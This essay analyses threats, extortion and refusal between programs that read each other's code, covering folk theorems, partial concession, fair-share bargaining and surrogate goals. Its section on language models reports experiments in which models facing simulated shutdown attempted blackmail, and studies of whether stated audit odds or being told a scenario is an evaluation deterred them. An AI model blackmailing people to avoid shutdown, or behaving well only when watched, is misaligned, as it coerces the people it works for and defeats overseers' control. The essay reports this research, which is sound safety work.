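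Bob has to be more generous if Alice can also lend on safer but less profitable terms. His robot has to cooperate about 88% of the time to make her prefer the full loan. For small enough simulation costs, there is an equilibrium in which both players profit. A threatener likewise has to raise p when the target has other options. If the firm can pay 1 for a backup that halves its loss from punishment, refusing with the backup costs 1 + 5p, so the threatener needs p above 0.6 to make conceding the cheapest option.

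Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other's action before responding, giving up some payoff to learn the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem does not cover threats that would hurt both sides if carried out, because it assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response that is worse for both than another available response. Punishing a refusal is such a response, since sparing it would be better for both.

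### Language models and stated probabilities

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about how AI systems respond to stated odds, but not about how they respond to code. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models acting as company agents faced a simulated shutdown and could try to prevent it by blackmail. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* then tested whether the risk of an audit would discourage such behaviour, using instructions that told Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and R1 the probability of an audit was 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour declined by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models engaged more with the number in their written reasoning.

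The models had only a sentence stating the probability and could not inspect any mechanism behind it. They may not have been weighing the odds. Sonnet 4 behaved about as well when the instructions merely said that the scenario was an evaluation, so a high stated probability may have worked partly by suggesting that someone was watching. Newer models may have little harmful behavior left to deter. In *From 8B to Frontier*, which covered 22 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among those that caused harm in 0–1% of runs under every condition, even when told that nobody would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still behaved harmfully.

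For a target that reads code and maximizes its expected payoff, only the product ph matters, so a 2% chance of losing 50 deters it as well as a 20% chance of losing 5. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared the same two combinations as audits during a model's training, and they did not work equally well. With the rare, severe audits, the trained model's win rate before a judge was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% it reached without audits. The win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit probability, although even the rare audits made a clear difference on another of the paper's measures. A model in training has to learn from the penalties it receives, which are few at 2%, whereas a program that reads p in an opponent's code can respond to a punishment it has never experienced.

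## Programs that refuse every threat

A target that only compares its expected losses will concede to RANDOM_THREATENER. Its owner could instead submit REFUSER, which refuses every threat regardless of the other program's code. Anyone who reads REFUSER's code can see that threatening it gains nothing. REFUSER therefore does well against threateners that act on what they read, but does badly if it is threatened anyway.

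### The range of equilibria

Extortion and refusal can both be equilibria of the same program game, and a general theorem gives the full range of possibilities. The theorem uses each player's *min-max payoff*, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond optimally. In the demand game, the target can hold the threatener to 0 by always refusing, because the threatener then does best by sparing the target. The threatener can hold the target to −10 by always punishing, because the target then does best by refusing.

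Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs that the players can reach by randomizing independently and that gives each player at least their min-max payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* notes that the programs need no loops and that the players need to play the game only once.

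Cooper and colleagues point out that the proof relies on programs that compare texts. Each program checks whether the other is the one the equilibrium prescribes. If it is, the program plays its part in the chosen outcome. Otherwise, it takes the action that holds the other player to their min-max payoff, so a player gains nothing by switching programs.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to outcomes that require coordinated randomizing. In one of its examples, two players can each fight or give way. If only one gives way, that player gets nothing and the other gets 10. If both give way, neither gets anything, and if both fight, they get 2 each on average. Players who randomize separately can reach at most 3⅛ each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. If a shared coin toss decides who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

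The players can hold this lottery without an outsider. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the commitment devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If one player draws a number at random with equal odds across the whole range, the result is just as random whatever the other submits, so neither can rig it.

The demand game doesn't need a shared lottery, because the two actions affect the payoffs separately. If the target concedes with probability x and the threatener punishes with probability y, the payoffs are

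(4x − 5y, −4x − 10y),

and varying x and y independently already reaches every average of the four cells. The equilibrium payoffs are the pairs of this form with 4x − 5y at least 0 and −4x − 10y at least −10.

Full extortion, with payoffs (4, −4), is an equilibrium outcome. THREATENER and TARGET produce it, and so do RANDOM_THREATENER and a target program that concedes only to RANDOM_THREATENER's exact source code. If the target's owner switches to a program that refuses RANDOM_THREATENER, the owner's expected payoff falls from −4 to −5. The threatener cannot gain by switching because it already receives its highest possible payoff.

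Full resistance is also an equilibrium outcome, in which REFUSER faces a program that always spares the target and the payoffs are (0, 0). The target can't get more than 0, and a threatener that switches to punishing REFUSER with probability y gets −5y.

All the splits in between are also possible. For example, the payoffs (2, −2) result when the target's program concedes half the time to one particular threatener program and refuses all others. That threatener program never punishes this target program, even when it refuses, but punishes all others. A target that switches programs gets at most −10, and a threatener that switches gets at most 0.

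The theorem even allows an equilibrium in which the target always concedes and the threatener still punishes it 60% of the time. The threatener's expected payoff is then 4 − 3 = 1, and the target's is −4 − 6 = −10. The threatener would prefer to stop punishing, but the target's program concedes only to this threatener program. The target can't do better by switching programs either, because the threatener's program punishes every other target program with certainty.

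Kalai and colleagues also let each player choose not to commit. The other side's device can then detect that the player has stayed out, but not what the player will do. In the demand game, this option doesn't protect the target, because the threatener's program can punish anyone who stays out.

A theorem with so many equilibria gives little guidance on which program to submit. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably manage this if they could talk first. But talking is less likely to settle the choice between (0, 0) and (4, −4), because the buyer and seller both want a sale, whereas here every gain for the threatener is an equal loss for the target.

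*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) identifies this as a general limit of folk theorems, since players may have to agree on what would happen without an agreement in order to agree on one outcome. If the threatener's owner expects extortion and submits RANDOM_THREATENER, while the target's owner expects resistance and submits REFUSER, the average payoffs are (−2.5, −5), which is worse for both than either (0, 0) or (4, −4).

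### The cost of refusing

If no threat arrives, REFUSER and a program that concedes to every threat both leave the target with 0. Against RANDOM_THREATENER, REFUSER loses 5 on average and the conceding program loses 4. In this comparison, refusal is *weakly dominated*, meaning that it is never better than conceding and sometimes worse.

Suppose the target faces a threat with probability q, whichever program its owner submits. The owner then loses 5q on average by refusing and 4q by conceding, so the owner should submit the conceding program even if q is one in a thousand.

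Game theorists often distrust an equilibrium in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy, because a small chance of a mistake by the opponent is enough to make that player want to switch. The resistance equilibrium has this weakness because it requires the target's owner to submit REFUSER, which has no advantage if nobody makes a mistake and a disadvantage if someone threatens by mistake.

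However, the comparison assumes that threateners treat the two targets alike. A threatener that can read the target's code may well leave REFUSER alone and threaten the conceding program.

### Threateners and targets that discriminate

To represent this possibility, the game needs a separate step in which the threatener's program decides whether to make a threat. If it makes no threat, both players get 0. If it makes one, the target's program reads the threatener's code and answers, and the threatener punishes a refusal with probability 0.5.

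An unselective threatener threatens every program, while a selective threatener first runs the target's code and makes its threat only if the target would concede to it.

Targets can be selective as well. A *discriminating target* concedes to unselective threateners and refuses selective ones:

```
DISCRIMINATOR(threatener_code):
    run threatener_code with REFUSER's code as its input
    if it makes a threat: return "concede"
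    otherwise: return "refuse"
```

A program that threatens even REFUSER will threaten any target, so refusing should gain DISCRIMINATOR nothing. If a program does not threaten REFUSER, it threatens only targets that would pay, so refusing prevents the threat. A selective threatener that runs DISCRIMINATOR gets a refusal and therefore makes no threat. The programs do not simulate each other forever, because REFUSER does not run any other program.

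The payoffs, with the threatener's first, are as follows.

| | Target concedes to every threat | Unconditional refuser | Discriminating target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Unselective threatener** | 4, −4 | −2.5, −5 | 4, −4 |
| **Selective threatener** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Refusing every threat is now a best reply to a selective threatener, because the unconditional refuser gets 0 while the target that concedes to every threat loses 4. But the discriminating target also gets 0 against the selective threatener, and against an unselective threatener it loses 4 where the refuser loses 5. The discriminating target weakly dominates both other target programs, because it never does worse than either and does better than each of them against one threatener.

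An owner who follows this reasoning submits the discriminating target. A threatener's owner who expects this would earn 0 by making no threat, 0 by threatening selectively and 4 by threatening unselectively, and so submits the unselective threatener. The target then gets −4. If the threatener's owner had been sure of meeting the unconditional refuser, threatening unselectively would have lost 2.5, and the target would have kept its 0.

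The discriminating target is thus the better program against any given threatener in the table, but it gives threateners a reason to be unselective. The table has four equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In two of them, an unselective threatener collects 4, either from the discriminating target or from the target that always concedes. In the other two, the unconditional refuser faces a selective threatener or one that makes no threat, and both players get 0.

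These results depend on the table having only three threateners. If owners can submit any program, no program dominates REFUSER, because someone could write a threatener that spares a target only if its text exactly matches REFUSER's and punishes every other target. But a target's owner would need some reason to expect such a threatener.

### The argument for refusing anyway

Defenders of unconditional refusal accept that, once a threat has been made, refusing leads to a worse outcome than giving in. They argue that people make threats because threats work, and that threateners look at a target's policy before deciding whether to make a threat. They conclude that the target's owner should judge the whole policy, including its effect on which threats are made, rather than the reply to a single threat. Critics have objected to each step of this argument.

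A threatener who cares only about this one game has no reason to threaten a program known to refuse. But a threatener who uses an unselective program with p = 0.5 on many targets profits if more than 38.5% of them concede. If half of all targets concede, the refusers are threatened too, because the threats work on enough of the others.

Some threateners may also gain from carrying out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a mafia member who wins respect by showing that he is ruthless. The paper suggests that such displays harm the threatener more often than not, since they also discourage people from cooperating with him, but says this is far from clear. If respect is worth more to him than the 5 he loses by punishing, refusing will not deter him.

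*The Blackmail Equation*, a post about a model that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes a case in which the threatener reads the target's policy first. A baron and a countess have had an affair. The baron can reveal it, which would leave each of them 100 worse off, or stay silent. The countess can pay him 10 or not.

The baron chooses among four tactics. He can stay silent whatever the countess does, reveal the affair whatever she does, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it only if she does not. To evaluate a tactic, he assumes that she knows it and responds as well as she can. She pays only under the last tactic, blackmail, which earns him 10. Always revealing the affair earns him −100, and the other two tactics earn him 0. He therefore chooses blackmail, the countess pays, and the affair stays secret. His choice is the same however much the revelation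 would hurt him, as long as he can commit to revealing the affair if she doesn't pay.

In the model, the baron can choose a rule, but the countess can choose only whether to pay, and she must treat his tactic as a fact that she can't influence. The post calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage" and argues that he and the countess can't both occupy it.

A commenter asked what would stop the countess from having committed never to respond to blackmail. If the baron evaluates his tactics against a countess with that commitment, blackmail earns him −100 and silence earns him 0, so he stays silent. The reasoning that favoured the baron now favours the countess, because her reply is now fixed in the model. Other commenters disagreed about whether the outcome depends on who commits first.

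*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both sides have visible source code and can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener may predict a refusal and give up, but at first glance it is just as plausible that the target will predict the punishment and comply. The threatener's owner can also use the defenders' argument. Targets read the threatener's policy before answering and comply because they expect punishment, so the owner can argue that a policy of always punishing should be judged as a whole rather than by the threatener's losses after a refusal.

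The three-by-three table also shows that being read by the threatener's *program* gives the unconditional refuser no advantage over the discriminating target. A selective threatener reads the target before making a threat, but the discriminating target refuses selective threateners too. The refuser does better only if the threatener's *owner* learns about the target before choosing a program and responds by not submitting an unselective one. If both owners submit their programs simultaneously, the target's choice cannot affect the threatener's choice of program, and choosing the refuser can help only if the threatener's owner already expects to meet one.

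**The owner should judge a program's policy for responding to threats, rather than its reply to a threat already made.** The philosopher Schwarz discusses a similar case in his review of functional decision theory, which says that agents should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. Donald would be better off if she knew he was irrational enough to refuse. According to Schwarz, the standard view of such cases is that people can benefit from being irrational, which doesn't show that refusing is rational. Once Stormy has made her threat, refusing can no longer prevent it, and paying costs Donald less than refusing.

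This objection has less force in a program game, because the target's owner makes only one choice, which program to submit, and makes it before any threat arrives. Someone who thinks it is irrational to refuse once threatened can still agree that it was better to submit a program that refuses, just as someone might sensibly lock away money they would later be tempted to spend.

The objection applies again if the owner can edit the program after a threat arrives. At that point, the owner would rather give in and lose 4 than refuse and lose 5, and a threatener who foresees this will make the threat. The refusal, like the threat, must therefore be one that its owner can't later change.

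An owner who can't lock the code might instead be able to increase their own loss from conceding. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the United States' public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists, which means the government would lose credibility if it paid. Suppose the firm in the demand game stakes enough of its reputation that it would lose 6 in total by conceding, rather than 4. It then prefers to refuse when p is 0.5, even after the threat has arrived, and the threatener needs p above 0.6 to make it concede. But if the threatener does choose a p that high, the firm must either concede and lose at least 6 or refuse and lose even more.

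### Threats with nobody behind them

The argument for refusal assumes that someone responds to the target's policy. But the unattended box, which will destroy the firm's files unless the firm pays 4, behaves the same way whatever the firm's policy is.

Writers on decision theory discuss this as the problem of a stone with a threat written on it. Some would respond to the stone exactly as they would to a person making the same threat, on the grounds that a target will have fewer stones thrown at it if it considers only what a threatener does and ignores how the threatener works inside.

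Critics reply with the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, since holding course won't make boulders any less likely to roll into the road. The same is true of a charging animal that can't predict how the driver will react. But if drivers swerve for anything they can't influence, a person who wants them to swerve has a reason to act through something they can't influence, such as a device or a junior employee with no authority to negotiate.

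The usual solution is to consider how the blackmailer came to be that way. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposes giving in only to blackmailers who would have threatened even a committed refuser, and only if nobody deliberately made those blackmailers behave that way. Similarly, a driver following this rule would swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that somebody rolled down the hill to make drivers swerve.

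Under the rule, the firm's right response depends on how the box came to exist. If the box is a faulty backup system, the firm should pay, because its policy has no effect on how many backup systems fail. If a criminal built the box because he expected firms to pay, the firm should refuse, even if he has since died and nobody will collect the money. Refusing this box gains the firm nothing. Any benefit comes from other boxes that people don't build because they know the firm's policy.

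A firm may not be able to tell the two kinds of box apart. Suppose that over some period it meets *a* accidental boxes whatever it does. It also meets *b* boxes built by criminals if it has a policy of paying, and none of those if it is known to refuse. Paying costs 4(a + b) and refusing costs 10a. Refusing is therefore cheaper if

10a < 4(a + b), or equivalently b > 1.5a.

So the firm should refuse every box if criminals would have built more than 60% of those it would otherwise face. If they would have built only half, then for every two boxes, one criminal and one accidental, refusing costs 10 and paying costs 8. The calculation also assumes that criminals know the firm's policy and respond to it. If some would build boxes anyway, those boxes count as accidental in the calculation.

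### How far refusal must reduce threats

A similar calculation applies to threats in general. Let R be the average number of threats that an unconditional refuser receives over some period, and let D be the number that a discriminating target receives. Each threat costs the refuser ph on average. The discriminating target receives threats only from unselective threateners, and concedes to each at a cost of c. Refusal is the better policy if

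R × ph < D × c, or equivalently R < (c/ph) × D.

At p = 0.5, c/(ph) is 4/5 = 0.8, so refusal has to prevent more than 20% of threats. If the discriminating target receives 50 threats, it loses 50 × 4 = 200. A refuser loses 5 per threat, so it does better if it receives fewer than 40. If punishment is certain, c/(ph) falls to 0.4 and refusal has to prevent more than 60% of threats, so the refuser must receive fewer than 20.

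| Punishment probability p | Average loss per refused threat | Refusal must cut threats by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% |

These percentages can also describe would-be threateners. Suppose some of them investigate each target before choosing a program and leave known refusers alone, while the rest threaten everyone. At p = 0.5, refusal is worthwhile if more than a fifth of them investigate. If none do, R equals D, and the refuser loses 1 more per threat than the discriminating target, as the weak-dominance comparison implied.

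*Factors of extortion scenarios* expresses the same idea in words, recommending refusal if it *sufficiently* raises the chance of not receiving the threat. How much is sufficient depends heavily on the size of the punishment compared with the demand. The countess would lose 10 by paying the baron and 100 if he revealed the affair, so c/ph is 0.1, and a policy of refusal is worthwhile for her only if it prevents more than 90% of such threats. Someone who faces a small demand backed by a large and certain punishment needs to be very confident that refusing will deter threats.

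A threatener can exploit this by raising p, the probability of punishment. If p goes from 0.5 to 1, a refusal policy that prevents 40% of threats is no longer worthwhile for the target. But the threatener's expected loss from each refusal also doubles, from 2.5 to 5, which may lead more threateners to investigate their targets first. The formula treats R and D as fixed, so it doesn't show how they will change when the threatener changes p.

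A firm will find it harder to benefit from refusing threats if nobody can read its code, because it may have to refuse some before anyone believes that it will. At p = 0.5, each refusal costs the firm 1 more than paying would. If the firm would otherwise pay 4 for each later threat, a refusal is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.25 later threats on average. When punishment is certain, a refusal costs 6 more than paying, so it has to prevent more than 1.5 later threats on average. Readable code can save the firm this expense because threateners can see in advance that it will refuse.

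A refuser can also try to make threats more expensive for the threatener. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money but costs her $500. If she threatens many people like Bob and always punishes those who refuse, she makes a profit if more than a third of them pay. If each of them also has a button that costs Alice $2,000 and its owner $1,000, and is certain to press it if she presses hers, punishing a refusal costs Alice $2,500. She then needs more than 71% of them to pay to make a profit.

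The extra $1,000 also makes refusing more expensive for Bob. Without his button, refusal has to prevent more than 90% of the threats he would otherwise pay off, and with it, about 91%. In this case, retaliation greatly reduces Alice's prospects while barely raising the percentage of threats that Bob's refusal has to prevent. It works only if Alice believes that Bob will press a button that costs him $1,000 after he has already lost his other money. Bob's program can commit him to pressing it, which also makes the program a threat under the cost-based definition.

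## Programs that give in some of the time

At p = 0.5, REFUSER loses 5 on average whenever someone threatens it. A target that always concedes loses only 4, but it makes threats profitable. A program can also mix refusing and conceding through *partial concession*, in which it concedes with a probability just low enough to make the threat unprofitable.

### Conceding slightly too rarely

A threatener with many targets breaks even when a share pk/(g + pk) of them concede, which is 38.5% at p = 0.5. The same number can serve as a cap for a single target that decides at random. Its program only has to stay a little below the cap:

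```
PARTIAL_CONCEDER(threatener_code, r):
    p = chance that threatener_code punishes a refusal
    if p*h is no more than c: return "refuse"
    limit = p*k / (g + p*k)
    if r is less than limit - 0.005: return "concede"
    otherwise: return "refuse"
```

With p at 0.5, this program concedes 38% of the time. Threatening it yields 0.38 × 4 − 0.62 × 2.5 = −0.03 on average, while leaving it alone yields 0, so a selective threatener that reads the code makes no threat. If a threat arrives anyway, the program loses 0.38 × 4 + 0.62 × 5 = 4.62 on average, which is less than REFUSER loses.

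The random number r must come after the threat. A threatener that could predict r would make threats only when it was low, and would collect 4 each time without ever having to punish.

| Punishment probability p | Highest safe rate of concession | Average loss per threat | REFUSER's loss per threat | Threats the policy must prevent | Threats REFUSER must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 4.6 | 5 | 13% | 20% |
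| 0.8 | 50% | 6 | 8 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 6.7 | 10 | 40% | 60% |

The last two columns give the share of threats that each policy must prevent to do better than the discriminating target, which loses 4 per threat. With these payoffs, the figure for partial concession is always a third lower.

The drawback of giving in some of the time is a weaker deterrent. A threatener loses an average of 2.5 by threatening REFUSER but only 0.03 by threatening a partial conceder, so even a small benefit that the target didn't account for can make the threat worthwhile.

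The more the threatener would lose by punishing, the more often the target can safely give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains anything. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 2 on average. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver can therefore give in nearly every time without making the commitment worthwhile. In the demand game, the threatener loses much less by punishing, so the target has to refuse most of the time. If the threatener lost only 0.5 by punishing, the target could safely give in less than 6% of the time.

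### Accepting unfair offers

The idea comes from work on bargaining between agents that disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first thinks 12 points each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If neither compromises, they defect throughout and get 8 each. The first player can instead accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second then gains nothing by asking for 13.

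This requires a suitable bargain between the fair one and no deal. A lottery can create one, as Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, showed for the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Suppose the sum is 10, the responder considers 5 each fair, and the proposer keeps 6. If the responder accepts with probability x, the proposer gets 6x on average. This is less than the 5 from a fair offer if

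6x < 5, or equivalently x < 5/6.

If the proposer keeps 6 and offers 4, and the responder accepts 83% of the time, the proposer gets 4.98 on average and the responder gets 3.32. The responder would get nothing from such offers if it always rejected them, but if it always accepted, proposers would have a reason to keep 6 every time.

Under Yudkowsky's formula, the responder accepts an offer q below 5 with probability (5/(10 − q)) raised to the power 1.01, so the proposer's average payoff falls slightly as the offer gets worse. He compares this rule with human subjects' acceptance rates from a published experiment.

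| Offer | Acceptance under the formula | Proposer's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 4.99 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71.2% | 4.98 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 4.98 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55.2% | 4.97 | 20% | 1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the formula prescribes. But subjects who did well on a test of careful reasoning accepted 92% of offers of 4, so a proposer facing them would have averaged 5.52 by keeping 6 and only 4.95 by splitting evenly. People are also far more willing to accept 2 if they know that the proposer could not have offered more. This is consistent with rejecting low offers to discourage them, since rejection can't discourage a proposer who had no alternative.

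Partial acceptance matters most when two programs are built on honestly different views of a fair split. If the proposer's program always keeps 6 and the responder's program rejects anything below 5, they never make a deal. If the responder uses the formula instead, they make one 83% of the time. When the two views of a fair share differ by only 0.01, the formula loses about one deal in 500, while blanket rejection loses them all. The proposer can use the same method against a responder that accepts only 9, by offering 9 half the time and 1 otherwise. The responder then averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would get from an even split.

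The failed deals leave both players worse off. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can avoid waste entirely while giving the other side no reason to lie about its preferences. He presented it as an informal suggestion, and nobody had derived it from more basic principles of rational choice. *Cooperative Oracles*, a follow-up to the 2013 post, makes part of the idea precise by giving each player a "fair set", the set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

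Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule in a comment on the 2013 post, in which each player gets what the *other* considers that player's fair share. In the example, the proposer would get 5 and the responder 4, and only 1 would go to waste. But a proposer who claimed that 9 was fair would still get 5, while the responder's share would fall to 1. Since exaggerating doesn't reduce the proposer's own share, the proposer could threaten to do it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, exaggerating always leaves the proposer slightly worse off.

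Repeated offers cause a different problem. Suppose the proposer offers 1, which the responder accepts 55% of the time, and offers 5 if the responder rejects it. The proposer averages 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.2. The responder can prevent this by treating its first rejection as final, but then it also turns down better offers made for good reasons, such as new information about what the goods are worth. Alternatively, it can reject every unfair offer until the proposer's last one, and only then draw a random number to decide whether to accept, but it may not be able to tell which offer is the last.

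Critics also ask whether a program should revise its idea of fairness if others keep rejecting its offers. Revising it could make the program exploitable again, but if the program never does, 45% of deals fail when the two sides are as far apart as 9 and 5. One defender replied that a program dealing with strangers should probably not revise its idea, and certainly not towards a lopsided split.

### Fair shares when one side can do damage

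The cap of 38.5% assumes that the threatener's fair share in the demand game is 0. Some bargaining theories would give it more. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations with threats. Each player first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree. The players then bargain over the gain from agreeing instead of carrying out both threats. If they can pay each other and both measure payoffs in money, they divide this gain equally.

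In the demand game, the target's best threat is to refuse and the threatener's is to punish, so the fallback is (−5, −10). By agreeing to avoid it, the players gain 15 in total, or 7.5 each. The threatener ends up with −5 + 7.5 = 2.5 and the target with −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, so the target gives up 2.5 to avoid the fallback. If the punishment instead lowered the target's payoff by 100, the threatener would end up with 47.5. The threatener gains half of any increase in the damage it could do, although it never does the damage.

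Nash's solution depends on the players being bound to threats they would rather not carry out. In a program game, the code binds them. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave Nash's solution what they consider a firmer foundation, and found that enforcing threats is much less problematic in repeated games than in Nash's one-off setting. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining move by move, both with and without commitment, and got different results unless they added further assumptions.

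A target that accepted 2.5 as the threatener's fair share would give in far too often for its own good. The threatener's average payoff, 4x − 2.5(1 − x), stays below 2.5 as long as x is below 77%, so the cap on x would rise to 77%. A threatener could raise the cap further by finding more damaging punishments.

The *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction") is an attempt to remove this incentive. One player, chosen at random, moves first and expects the other to respond selfishly. The first player can also pay the second to respond in the way that is best for both together. It pays only enough to compensate the second player for what it gives up, and keeps the rest of the gain. The second player can then propose a still better joint plan, as long as the first gets at least as much as before. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

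If the threatener can only punish unconditionally, its ROSE value in the demand game is 0. Punishment lowers the target's payoff by 10 whether the target concedes or refuses, so it gives the target no new reason to concede, and the threatener gains nothing from it. Making the punishment harsher doesn't raise the threatener's ROSE value.

Code that punishes only if the target refuses does better. If the threatener moves first with such code, the target's best response is to concede, so the threatener gets 4. If the target moves first, it refuses, and both get 0 because the threatener then has no reason to punish. On average, the threatener gets 2 and the target gets −2.

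| Threatener's share | Punishment costs the target 10 | Punishment costs the target 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's variable threats | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| ROSE, unconditional punishment | 0 | 0 |
| ROSE, punishment only after a refusal | 2 | 2 |

Under the ROSE value, a conditional threat still benefits the threatener, but the size of the benefit depends on what the threatener demands rather than on how badly it could hurt the target. This only partly protects the target. When players cannot pay each other, there can also be several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which one to use.

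Resisting destructive threats this way can also deprive honest sellers of their profit. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can hand it over or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so that option counts as a destructive threat under the ROSE value, and the customer pays him about a cent. To cover ingredients costing $1, he would have to agree on a price with her before baking. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the loaf, she might agree to pay $2.02 if she does.

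### Getting the numbers wrong

PARTIAL_CONCEDER can find p in the threatener's code, but g and k may not be there. If the threatener loses only 2 by punishing but the target believes it loses 5, the target concedes 38% of the time and the threatener makes an average of 0.38 × 4 − 0.62 × 1 = 0.90 per threat. The threatener therefore has a reason to overstate this loss, or to understate what a concession is worth. Without binding code, overstating the loss would make the threat less believable. Binding code removes this drawback because the target knows that punishment will follow anyway.

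Benefits outside the game can reduce what a threatener loses by punishing. If a criminal loses 5 by destroying a firm's files but gains 3 in reputation, his net loss is 2. The target should ignore gains from frightening other victims when deciding whether the criminal's program makes a threat, but it has to include them when calculating how often it can concede. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky similarly warns that an unfair trade may not penalize the other side if it can go next door and get the same deal again.

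A threatener can also split one demand into several. Suppose four programs each demand 1, and their common owner carries out a single punishment with probability 0.5 if the target refuses any of them. Judged separately, each demand has a cap of 2.5/(1 + 2.5) = 71%. If the target draws a separate random number for each demand and concedes at that rate, it gives up about 2.9 on average and refuses at least one demand 74% of the time. The owner loses about 1.9 on average by punishing, leaving a profit of about 1. To prevent this, the target has to recognize that the demands belong together and treat them as one demand for 4.

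Similarly, a threatener might repeat a refused demand before deciding whether to punish. With two chances to get a concession, it succeeds 62% of the time and makes a profit of about 1.5. The target should draw its random answer once and give that same answer each time the demand is repeated.

Conceding some of the time does not deter an unselective threatener. Against one, the target loses 4.62, while the discriminating target would lose 4. If threateners respond only to the average target, the rate at which a target can safely concede also depends on what other targets do. Yudkowsky gives an example from the ultimatum game. If most responders accept offers of 3 with probability 70%, proposers average 4.90 from those offers, less than they would get by offering 5. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts them with probability 90%, offering 3 becomes more profitable. In the demand game,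 if 5% of targets always concede, the rest have to concede less than about 35% of the time, instead of less than 38.5%.

Supporters of partial concession advise a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright. If the target knows something about them, it can concede at a rate that would be safe in the worst plausible case. For example, if k could be anywhere from 2 to 5, the target should assume it is 2. This lowers the cap to 1/(4 + 1) = 20% and raises the target's average loss from 4.6 to 4.8. If k might be close to zero, the target can almost never concede, and its program behaves almost exactly like REFUSER.

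Supporters make an exception for natural hazards such as the rolling boulder, since these aren't threats. Yudkowsky makes the same exception for nature when he discusses rejecting unfair offers, saying that a farmer should not refuse a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair".

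## Programs that deflect threats or soften their execution

PARTIAL_CONCEDER loses 4.62 on average when someone threatens it, and 3.1 of this comes from punishment after a refusal. A target can avoid that part of the loss without conceding more often if it gets threateners to aim their punishments at something its owner does not value.

### Surrogate goals

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that is worthless to its owner but which the agent defends as firmly as a real one. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he makes it, she has lost nothing she originally cared about.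 Few people could change their values like this, but a programmer can easily write a program that behaves as if it had such a goal.

In the demand game, burning money can play the part of the sphere. The criminal loses 5 by destroying the firm's files. Suppose he could instead burn 5 of his own money, which would leave the files intact. A firm that cared only about its files would ignore a threat to do that. This program takes it seriously:

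```
DEFLECTOR(threatener_code):
    if threatener_code burns its owner's money after a refusal,
       and its owner could have punished at the same cost:
        translated = threatener_code with "burn" changed to "punish"
        return DEFAULT(translated)
    otherwise: return DEFAULT(threatener_code)
```

DEFAULT is whatever program the firm would have submitted without a surrogate goal. It receives only the translated threat, so it responds to a threat to burn 5 as it would to a threat to spend 5 on destroying the files. With p at 0.5, the average payoffs are as follows, with the threatener's first.

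| | Target concedes | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to destroy the files** | 4, −4 | −2.5, −5 |
| **Threat to burn money** | 4, −4 | −2.5, 0 |

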